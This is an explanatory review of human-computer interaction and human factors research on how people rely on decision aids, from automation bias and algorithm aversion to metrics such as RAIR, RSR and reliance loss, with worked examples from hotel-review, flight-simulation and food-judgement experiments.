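# How people relied on classification decision aids: human-computer interaction research before large language models

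## The decision aids that were studied and the older research behind them

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a label, score or recommendation to use in making a decision. Examples include a bank's default score for a loan applicant and software that marks a chest X-ray as suspicious. From about 2018 to 2022, before systems that write whole answers came into wide use, researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people work with computers) ran many experiments on decision aids. They wanted to know when people follow or reject the advice, and what on the screen helps them tell good advice from bad.

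Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. In one trial, the participant reads a review that calls the Swissotel in Chicago the cleanest hotel the writer has ever stayed in and praises the pool, the hot tub and the short walk to Millennium Park. A message above the review says "The machine predicts that the below review is genuine" and notes that the machine is right about 87% of the time. The participant then presses "Genuine" or "Deceptive". Each participant judged 20 reviews. They were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online and usually have no expertise in them, and they earned five cents a review plus a 40% bonus for each correct answer.

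The ground truth is the answer researchers count as correct when they score a decision. Here it depends on where the review came from. Ott and colleagues had earlier collected 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid crowd workers to make up 800 more. So the Swissotel review is deceptive if a paid writer invented it, however plausible it sounds. Lai and Tan concede that the text alone cannot always show whether a review is deceptive, since anyone could copy a real guest's review word for word and post it as their own.

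Reliance is whether the participant follows the advice. Trust is the participant's attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A participant may distrust the system and still follow its advice. Many authors use the words loosely. Lai and Tan, for example, use "trust" for the share of cases in which people follow the system, which is reliance.

If a paid writer invented the Swissotel review, a participant who presses "Genuine" has followed wrong advice, which is overreliance. If a real guest wrote it, a participant who presses "Deceptive" has rejected right advice, which is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

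| | Participant follows the label | Participant rejects the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Label is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Rejecting a wrong label guarantees the right answer only when there are two possible labels. When there are more, as in medical diagnosis, a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one.

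Most of these researchers hoped for complementary performance, in which person and system together do better than either does alone. The hotel task shows how hard this is. Participants judged 51.1% of reviews correctly without help, which is about chance, and the model alone reached 87%, so the pair would have to beat 87%. Out of 100 reviews, the model gets 13 wrong. A participant who corrects half of those errors gains six or seven reviews, but loses that gain by rejecting seven of the 87 correct labels. When Lai and Tan showed participants both the label and the 87% figure, they reached 74.6%, far better than people working alone but clearly worse than if they had accepted every label. They must have rejected at least about one in seven of the model's correct labels.

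A participant who followed every label would have scored 87% but overrelied on the model in every case it got wrong. High accuracy and appropriate reliance are different goals, and when the model is much more accurate than the person, trying to raise accuracy mostly means persuading people to defer to the model.

### The typical study

Most experiments of the period followed the same design as the hotel study but used other decisions. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, searched the proceedings of seven conferences from 2018 to 2021 and grouped the tasks used in the studies by field. In law the usual task was recidivism prediction, in which the participant reads a short profile of a defendant and judges whether police will arrest that person again within two years. The profiles often came from the COMPAS dataset, which became famous after the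 news organisation ProPublica reported on bias in the recidivism algorithms of American courts. Some researchers varied the question. For example, Green and Chen asked how likely a defendant was to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

In the income task, participants guess whether a person with a given profile earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that Lai and colleagues call outdated and somewhat arbitrary. In the loan task, they judge how likely an applicant is to default. Medical tasks range from naming a disease from a list of symptoms to reading a chest X-ray. Other tasks are invented, such as choosing medicine for an alien, so that any layperson can attempt them and researchers can control what participants know beforehand. Results from the alien task may not apply to real patients, and reviewers later raised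 similar concerns about other popular tasks.

Researchers built these studies from records whose outcomes they already knew, such as whether police rearrested a defendant or whether a borrower repaid a loan. They trained a model on some of the records and kept the rest for the experiment. Lai and Tan trained theirs on 80% of their 1,600 reviews and drew every trial from the other 320. Their model was a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and it output only one of two labels. Other models gave a probability or a risk score, but the set of possible outputs was always fixed in advance. Researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one version of the screen, for example, with or without the model's accuracy shown. Lai and Tan assigned 80 crowd workers to each version, so every review received five judgments per version.

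Each case is independent and requires one decision. Because researchers know the correct answer, they can sort decisions by whether the model was right and whether the person followed it. The terms overreliance and underreliance depend on this sorting, which is only as accurate as the ground truth. In the recidivism task, the records show only arrests, so a defendant who committed another crime but wasn't arrested counts as not having reoffended, and a participant who predicted that the defendant would reoffend is marked wrong.

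Lai and colleagues left out studies in which people create something or play games with a system, because they wanted to focus on decisions in which a human is the central decision-maker. Nearly everything the field learned about reliance between 2018 and 2022 therefore concerns advice that a person can accept or reject in a single click.

### Automation in cockpits and control rooms

Psychologists and engineers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, had worried for decades about similar problems among operators of aircraft and industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had studied process controllers, argued that designers automate what they can and leave operators to do the rest and watch the machine. Operators then lose the practice that kept them skilled, while the watching exhausts them. The rare moments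 when they must step in are also those that need the most skill. She concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than before, although designers had expected them to need less.

A crowd worker who checks a model's labels is in a similar but milder position to Bainbridge's operator. If the model is right 87 times in 100, most checks find no error. But the operator watches a process that runs by itself, whereas the user of a decision aid decides every case and so gets constant practice, at least in entering decisions.

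Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field a vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, for instance by failing to monitor it or by using it where it does not belong. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when operators switch off an alarm that has given too many false warnings. Abuse, which they attributed to designers and managers, is automating a job without regard for how this affects the people who remain in it. The terms overreliance and underreliance developed from misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley described how an operator treats a device over weeks or years, but later experimenters counted single cases, so one participant can overrely in the third review and underrely in the fourth.

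The best-known experiment from this tradition is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated prompt instead of checking for oneself. The experiment compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each did eight sessions of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and the map were always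 right.

The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of 100 events. It gave no prompt for six others, and for the remaining six it prompted an action that the gauges or the map contradicted. Missing an event because the aid gave no prompt is an error of omission, and following a wrong prompt is an error of commission. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. Only one of them followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

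Even so, the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the students without it. The table breaks down these totals. Its rows for missing and wrong prompts are calculated by subtracting the errors.

| Events | Number | Mean correct with the aid | Mean correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
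| Wrong prompt | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The unaided total adds up only if the students without the aid count as correct on all six wrong-prompt events, where they had no prompt to obey. On that reading, students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. The abstract of the published article states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which fits the twelve events on which the aid failed but not the total. Whether the aid did harm depends on how serious the errors on those twelve events were. An average is a poor guide to this in a cockpit, where a missed warning can matter more than a dozen routine button presses.

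The aid was 94% reliable at notifying students of events, but they estimated about 81%, and they rated the accuracy of its instructions about as low. Although they underestimated the aid, they still followed most of its wrong prompts. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The sample was 39 people, and they answered the questionnaire at the end of the session, so we cannot tell from these correlations whether the attitude or the errors came first.

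*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that professional pilots did no better in a related test. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the same pilots later answered on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

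Skitka's NASA report also describes an early attempt at a remedy, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every prompt. Some learned in training that they must check each prompt against the instruments, and others heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Neither working in pairs nor the word on the screen made a measurable difference. Students who heard the explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 after the instruction to verify. No measure reduced the number of missed events.

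Alberdi (2009) later objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a lazy or credulous user, and therefore a need for more training, when several different mechanisms can produce the same error. The objection is fair. It is safest to use the term only to mean that a person followed wrong advice, because counting such cases does not show why they happened.

Later experimenters adopted the ideal of calibrated trust from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Lee and See described trust as an attitude that guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also play a part. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and people overtrust or distrust a system when their trust is above or below that level. Designers should therefore aim for calibrated trust, whereas earlier designers had often simply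 wanted more trust. By this standard, Skitka's students distrusted the aid slightly but overrelied on it heavily, which is hard to explain if trust alone determines reliance.

### Forecasters, algorithms and advice

While human factors researchers were finding that people relied too much on machines, psychologists of judgment had long been puzzled by people who would not use them at all. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasters with simple statistical formulas, in areas such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas were more accurate. A pooled analysis of 136 studies in 2000 found that formulas were 10% more accurate on average. Yet professionals still preferred their own judgment. For decades the explanations were mostly guesses: people want perfect forecasts, think that a formula cannot learn, or find it dehumanising.

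Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, directly tested the explanation that people forgive human errors but not the same errors in an algorithm. They compared this to a driver who shrugs off their own bad detour but stops using the GPS after it suggests one. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used real application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to forecast how well each student had later done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made forecasts.

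The study had two stages. In the first, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw its own forecasts, the model's and the true results, and a control group skipped this stage. In the second stage, everyone made ten forecasts, with a dollar paid for each one within five percentiles of the true result. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their payment for all ten.

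People who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat the human forecaster. This pattern held across five studies, with samples of 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354. In two of them, run online, the researchers changed the task to ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. In the last of the five studies, the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own opinion cannot fully explain the result. The model forecast better than people did in every study, and abandoning it cost participants money on average.

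In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The result suggested that designers could encourage people to use an algorithm by giving them some control over its output, and interface researchers took up the idea.

A choice between oneself and a model for ten rounds is an all-or-nothing affair. Researchers on advice had a finer instrument, the judge-advisor set-up, which Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, then receives an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final answer that may or may not move. The judge alone decides. The weight of advice measures how far the answer moved:

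weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds and then sees advice of 163. The weight on the advice is 0 if the final answer is 143, 0.5 if it is 153, and 1 if it is 163. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging the two guesses is generally the best policy, so the weight should be about 0.5. People move only 30% to 35% of the way, which makes their answers less accurate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and it puts any advisor, human or machine, at a disadvantage to the person's own first opinion.

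Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this set-up to separate dislike of algorithms from people's preference for their own judgment. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants. The true weight was 164. Some people read that the advice was the average estimate of participants in a past study, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is an algorithm. The weight of advice was 0.45 among people told about an algorithm and 0.30 among the others. In the example above, a first guess of 143 would have moved to 152 in the algorithm group and to 149 in the other group.

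Logg and colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs and when 286 people guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. They asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the second experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who forecast professionally gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

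The name "algorithm appreciation" can mislead, because people in the weight experiment underrelied on advice even when they believed it came from an algorithm. The advice was off by one pound, and they moved less than halfway towards it. They relied even less on advice they believed came from other people.

### Why automation bias and algorithm aversion can both be true

One literature seems to show people following machines against the evidence, and the other seems to show people abandoning them at the first mistake. Much of the conflict comes from what the studies compared. Skitka and colleagues compared errors made with and without an aid, on events where the aid failed. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model make errors with people who had not. Logg and colleagues changed only what the advisor was called. These results don't contradict one another. Logg and colleagues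 complain that later writers cite the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues never claimed to find. In that paper's control groups, where nobody had seen the model perform, people chose the model more often than they chose a person.

Whether people rely on an aid probably depends most on how visible its errors are. Dietvorst's participants learned the true percentile after every forecast, so they could see each of the model's misses. In Skitka's simulator, participants could recognize a wrong prompt only by checking the gauge. People who accept advice without checking it never see the errors that would make them trust it less. If this explanation is right, the same person could follow an aid for months and then abandon it after one obvious failure.

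Effort also helps explain the difference. Skitka's students had one hand on a joystick and ten seconds to react to a gauge, and following the prompt saved them from checking the instruments. In the admissions task, people made one choice with money at stake, no time pressure and no other task. The pilots showed both attitudes within one afternoon. They shut down a healthy engine under a heavy workload, then wrote at a desk that they would never act on a single message. None of these experiments varied workload and feedback together, so how much of the difference each explains is a guess.

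The studies of decision aids after 2018 combined features of both traditions. The crowd workers had a model, a forecast and a bonus, like Dietvorst's participants, but they saw the advice one case at a time and often had no way of learning which labels were wrong, like Skitka's students. As a result, people both follow wrong advice and reject right advice in the same session, and the average rate at which they follow the model can hide both errors. For example, two participants might each judge 20 reviews with a model that is right on 17. The first follows all 17 right labels and rejects the three wrong ones. The second follows the three wrong labels and 14 of the right ones. Both follow the model 17 times, but the first judges all 20 reviews correctly and the second only 14.

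## How the experiments measured reliance

Sorting decisions by whether the advice was right lets researchers tell the participant who judged all 20 reviews correctly from the one who judged only 14. But a participant who presses "Deceptive" under a label that reads "deceptive" may have changed their mind or may have already thought so. To find out which, researchers have to collect an answer before showing the advice, and not all of them do.

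### Advice from the start, or after a first answer

In a concurrent protocol, such as the one in Lai and Tan's hotel study, participants see the advice from the start and answer once. Researchers can then compute how often the answers match the advice, separately for right and wrong advice. If they also compare accuracy with that of a control group without advice, they can learn how much the advice helped on average, but not which decisions it changed.

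In a sequential protocol, which researchers took from the judge-advisor set-up, the participant answers first, then sees the advice and may revise the answer. The informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice differ, because the participant then has to choose between them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found a sequential protocol in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, but they looked only for studies that measured appropriate reliance, a criterion that favours this design.

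Asking people to answer before they see the advice gives researchers extra information, but it may change how people treat the advice. Answering first takes effort and commits people to an opinion that they tend to overvalue, as the research on egocentric discounting found. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used answering first as a treatment. They listed it among cognitive forcing functions, interface steps that make people think before they accept advice, and expected participants to become curious when the system disagreed with them. They cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions if they saw the recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

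If answering before seeing the advice makes people more careful or more stubborn, the results of a sequential experiment may not hold for a loan officer whose software shows the score as soon as the file opens. A smaller problem is that some people change their minds on a second look even without advice. Researchers will attribute those changes to the system unless they include a group that answers twice without advice.

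### One hundred decisions

Suppose a person and a system each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. Before any advice, both are right in 50 cases, only the person is right in 15, only the system is right in 25, and both are wrong in 10, so the person scores 65% and the system 75%. The person then sees the system's answers and keeps their own wherever the two agree. They switch to the system's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where only the system was right, and in 9 of the 15 where only the person was right.

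| Before the advice | Cases | Final answer matches the system | Final answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Only the system right | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 89 | 76 |

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which works under either protocol:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions = 89/100 = 89%

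In 60 of those 89 cases the person and the system already agreed before the advice appeared, so a high agreement rate may mean only that they think alike. The switch fraction leaves those cases out, and therefore needs a first answer:

switch fraction = cases in which the person adopts the system's answer / cases of initial disagreement = 29/40 = 72.5%

Researchers can compute both figures without knowing a single correct answer, so neither figure can show whether the person followed the right advice. For that purpose Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

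RAIR = cases in which the person adopts the system's right answer / cases in which the person was first wrong and the system right = 20/25 = 80%

RSR = cases in which the person keeps their own right answer / cases in which the person was first right and the system wrong = 6/15 = 40%

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who always sided with the right answer would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the system's, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the system or on themselves. They also give an ethical reason for recording the first answer. A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of a system's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed it anyway, but the final decision is the same in both cases.

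The final score depends on these two rates and on how many cases of each kind there are. Here the person gets 50 + (0.80 × 25) + (0.40 × 15) = 76 right. They beat the system by one case because they reject wrong advice six times and right advice five times. If the system were better, so that only the system was right in 35 cases and only the person in 5, the same rates would give the person 50 + 28 + 2 = 80%, while the system alone would score 85%. So a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 40% can accompany complementary performance in one experiment and a score below the system's in another.

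We can use the switch fraction to test whether the person can tell good advice from bad. If they had switched in 72.5% of disagreements regardless of who was right, they would on average have gained 18.125 of the 25 cases and kept 4.125 of the 15. Their final accuracy would have been 72.25%, below the 75% they could get by accepting all the advice. They scored 76%, so choosing well when to switch added 3.75 percentage points.

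Overreliance has at least three definitions in use, and they give very different figures for this one person.

| What counts as overreliance | Cases | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up a right first answer for wrong advice | 9 | 15 in which only the person was right | 60% |
| Ending with the same answer as wrong advice | 19 | 25 in which the system was wrong | 76% |
| Giving up a right first answer for wrong advice | 9 | 40 initial disagreements | 22.5% |

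In a two-way task, the 60% is 100% minus RSR. The 76% includes ten cases that the person would have got wrong without help, but it is the only one of the three figures that a concurrent experiment can produce. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review gives the formula for the 22.5%. Two papers could report overreliance rates of 60% and 22.5% for identical behaviour.

Some researchers combine right and wrong advice in one score, the share of all cases in which the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. In a two-way task, this score equals final accuracy. If the system is right more often than wrong, the score rises when people follow advice more often, as long as the increase is spread evenly across right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a system's advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points for one form of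 advice and by 3.8 for another. But the explanations had about the same effect on following right advice as on following wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without. The researchers warn against reading the gain as a better ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Judging hotel reviews twice

Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures on a task close to Lai and Tan's. They recruited 200 people online and dropped one who failed a check. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 reviews from Ott and colleagues' collection without feedback. Participants first saw only the text, chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the system's label and could change both the answer and the rating. For 99 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had influenced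 the model most, while the other 100 saw only the label. Everyone received €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct final decision.

The model labeled 86% of reviews correctly in testing, but the researchers chose the reviews so that each participant saw eight right labels and eight wrong ones. With 16 randomly chosen reviews, the model would make about two errors, and a participant guessing at roughly chance level would at first be right on only one of them. RSR would then rest on a single decision per person, whereas with eight errors it rests on about four. Participants were not told the model's accuracy, so they were not given a misleading figure, but they could judge its quality only from two practice reviews and their own impression.

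| | Label only | Label and highlighted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighted words raised RAIR by about nine points, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly changed, falling by 2.4 points (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the system more often, since that would also have lowered RSR. But each RSR figure had a standard error of about three points, so the experiment could not rule out a larger drop.

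In the label-only group, the RSR was 71.87%. In a two-way task, this means that people switched to wrong advice in 28.13% of the cases where they had been right. They switched to right advice in 29.59% of the cases where they had been wrong. The two rates are almost the same, so these participants mostly kept their first answer whatever the system advised. The researchers also took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the figures do not support that, because people can get a high RSR by ignoring the advice. In the group with highlighted words, the rates were 30.55% for wrong advice and 38.87% for right advice, which suggests that the highlights helped people a little to tell right advice from wrong.

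The gain in accuracy was also small. Participants who saw highlighted words improved by 2.45 percentage points after the advice, or about four tenths of a review out of 16, while the others got 1.56 points worse. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a pair that beats both the person and the system alone, although most researchers they review apply it to single decisions. Neither group met their definition, and final accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy without advice. The article's text reports a larger rise in confidence in the group with explanations, but its table gives a rise of 0.06 points for that group and 0.19 for the other, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

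In the theoretical part of the paper, Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors from random ones. A model that always misreads reviews with a certain phrase makes a systematic error, which a person can learn to catch. Random errors have no pattern to learn. If all of a model's errors are random, a person does best by always following the model if it is more accurate than they are overall, and never following it if it is less accurate. In that case, an RSR of 40% would not be due to inattention, and a better interface could not improve it. To judge whether a person relied too much, researchers need to know how well that person could have detected the model's errors from the information on the screen.

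### Relying too much or choosing badly

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to build that question into the measurement in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They started from a contradiction in the older studies. When a person with a system does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, the person seems to have underrelied, since following every label would have scored higher. But researchers often find that such people lost points mostly by accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. The usual counts also treat all errors alike, although accepting a wrong label is a smaller mistake when one's own answer was no likelier to be right than when there was strong evidence against the label.

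Guo and colleagues compare the real participant with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the participant's own answer and the system's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the likelier one. They compute four scores. The baseline is the score from always following the system or always following the person, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score when choosing case by case. The constrained benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score if they must side with the system exactly as often as the participant did but can choose in which cases. The last score is the participant's own.

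reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − participant's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the share of the possible gain over the baseline that a person loses by following the system too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases. In the example of 100 decisions, the baseline is 75. A rational decision-maker who could always tell who was right would score 90, the benchmark, because both answers are wrong in ten cases. The possible gain is therefore 15. The person sided with the system in 29 of the 40 disagreements. A rational decision-maker who also sided with it 29 times would follow all 25 of its right answers and four wrong ones, and would score 50 + 25 + 11 = 86. The person scored 76. Reliance loss is therefore (90 − 86)/15, or 27%, and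 discrimination loss is (86 − 76)/15, or 67%. The person achieved the remaining 7% of the possible gain.

The result depends heavily on that benchmark of 90. If nothing on the screen gave a clue about who was right, the rational policy would be to side with the system in all 40 disagreements, since it is right in 25 of them. The person who sided with it in 29 would then have underrelied, whereas by the perfect benchmark, which calls for siding with the system 25 times, they overrelied. Any real task lies between these extremes. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate of the benchmark by treating the outcome of every case in the data as known, and a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and assuming the decision-maker knows only each group's typical outcome. Their main results use the upper estimate, which overstates how well the rational decision-maker would do and so tends to enlarge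 the losses in points. They report that the lower estimate gave the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, following every label would have scored higher than participants did with any version of the screen. It would also have beaten the constrained benchmark, which is the score participants would have reached by following labels just as seldom but choosing perfectly which ones to follow. The full benchmark was only marginally higher than the baseline, because the model was so much better than people that their own judgments added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design of this influential experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance, which is a harsh verdict but follows from that narrow margin.

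In the same data, participants who saw the model's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap over the review's words, but a lower discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see when the model was more likely than they were to be right. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the figure was the same for every review and could not have shown which labels were wrong.

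The other two reanalyses are more informative about people. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. They did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to overrely. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the model more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the lost points came from following it on the wrong questions, and participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain. A designer who sees overreliance will try to make people more sceptical in general, but here that would have recovered almost none of the lost points. People needed help judging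 which questions to follow the model on.

The last reanalysis, of an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, bears on whether to have people answer before they see the system's estimate. Participants judged whether a defendant would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Some saw the estimate from the start, and others answered first and then revised. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. If that is right, answering first brings people closer to the right amount of reliance but doesn't help them choose when to rely on the system. The evidence is shaky, however, because in the appendix, where they repeat the analysis with the lower estimate of the benchmark, they describe the difference in reliance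 loss the other way round.

The method has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers only choices between two given answers, so it does not apply when a person can settle on a number between their own estimate and the system's. It assumes that the person formed an opinion and looked at the advice, which some crowd workers may not do. In principle, the two losses call for different remedies, such as stating the model's accuracy for one and improving explanations or incentives for the other, but in practice a change to the interface will usually affect both.

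### Trust questionnaires and proxy tasks

All of these measures require real decisions with known answers, which are hard to collect. Researchers often used easier methods instead, such as asking people how much they trusted a system or which of two systems they preferred. Another common method was the proxy task, in which participants predicted the system's output instead of making the decision themselves. It tested whether an explanation had given people an accurate idea of how a model works, on the assumption that people who understood the model would also make good decisions with its help.

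Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both methods against real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, together with a simulated AI whose output the researchers had written. The AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgement either by showing four other plates that it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal an error, such as mistaking churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, or apples and beets for avocados and bacon. Participants who saw explanations saw each kind for half of the photographs.

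In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of each plate and guessed what the system would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw it without explanations, and 18 had no help.

| | Example plates | Ingredient list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing the system's decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
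| Guessing the system's decision: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Guessing the system's decision: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Making the decision: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Making the decision: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the system's output preferred the example plates, but people who made the decisions preferred the ingredient lists, so a designer who had run only the guessing (proxy) task would have predicted the wrong favourite. The questionnaires in the decision experiment were also a poor guide to performance. Participants trusted the system more when it listed ingredients, but they also overrelied on it more, accepting 52% of its wrong recommendations compared with 37% when it showed example plates.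 Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the results to effort. People have to study the explanation to guess the system's output in the proxy task, so they come to like the explanation that is easier to use. Participants in the proxy experiment did rate the ingredient lists as more demanding. Someone who is deciding about a plate of food can skip the explanation and take the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people did so with the ingredient lists, and perhaps also took the harder explanation as a sign of a more competent system. The pattern of errors fits this conjecture, but the experiment didn't measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

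Overall accuracy also looked identical for the two kinds of decision support, and the researchers found the difference only by scoring cases with right and wrong advice separately. Participants with explanations were right 74% of the time, against 68% with a bare recommendation and 46% with no help. But they would have scored about 75% by accepting every recommendation.

Questionnaires can partly predict how much people rely on a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on a system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. This is compatible with the food experiments, since a person's attitude can partly predict how much advice they follow without predicting whether they follow the right advice. Questionnaires can also miss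 differences in behaviour altogether. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the two groups had almost equal trust scores, 4.45 and 4.40, although one group adopted right advice noticeably more often.

Buçinca and colleagues ran into another measurement problem by accident. They asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to make the same food decisions in person while thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use an interface. Eight preferred the example plates and ten found them easier to understand. These results matched those from the proxy task but contradicted those from the online participants, who had made the same decisions in silence. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people think about them. The sample was too small, and too unlike crowd workers, to prove this. But if they are right, asking people to explain their reliance can change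 it, much as asking for a first answer may.

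## Online experiments on showing predictions, accuracy and confidence

The most direct way to help people decide whether to follow a prediction is to tell them how reliable it is. From 2019, researchers tried this in online experiments, mostly with crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some experiments told participants the model's accuracy on many past cases, and some let them see how it performed on cases they had just judged. Others showed a confidence score, the model's estimated probability that a particular answer is right.

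### Nine versions of the hotel-review screen

Lai and Tan compared nine versions of their screen, and people did best when they saw the model's label together with the 87% figure. Other participants saw only the review, and three groups saw a clue about the model's reasoning without its label. For two of these groups, the screen highlighted the ten words with the heaviest weights in the model, either in one colour or in a heatmap with darker shades for heavier words. The colours did not show whether a word pointed to a genuine or a deceptive review, because that would have revealed the label. The third group saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive.

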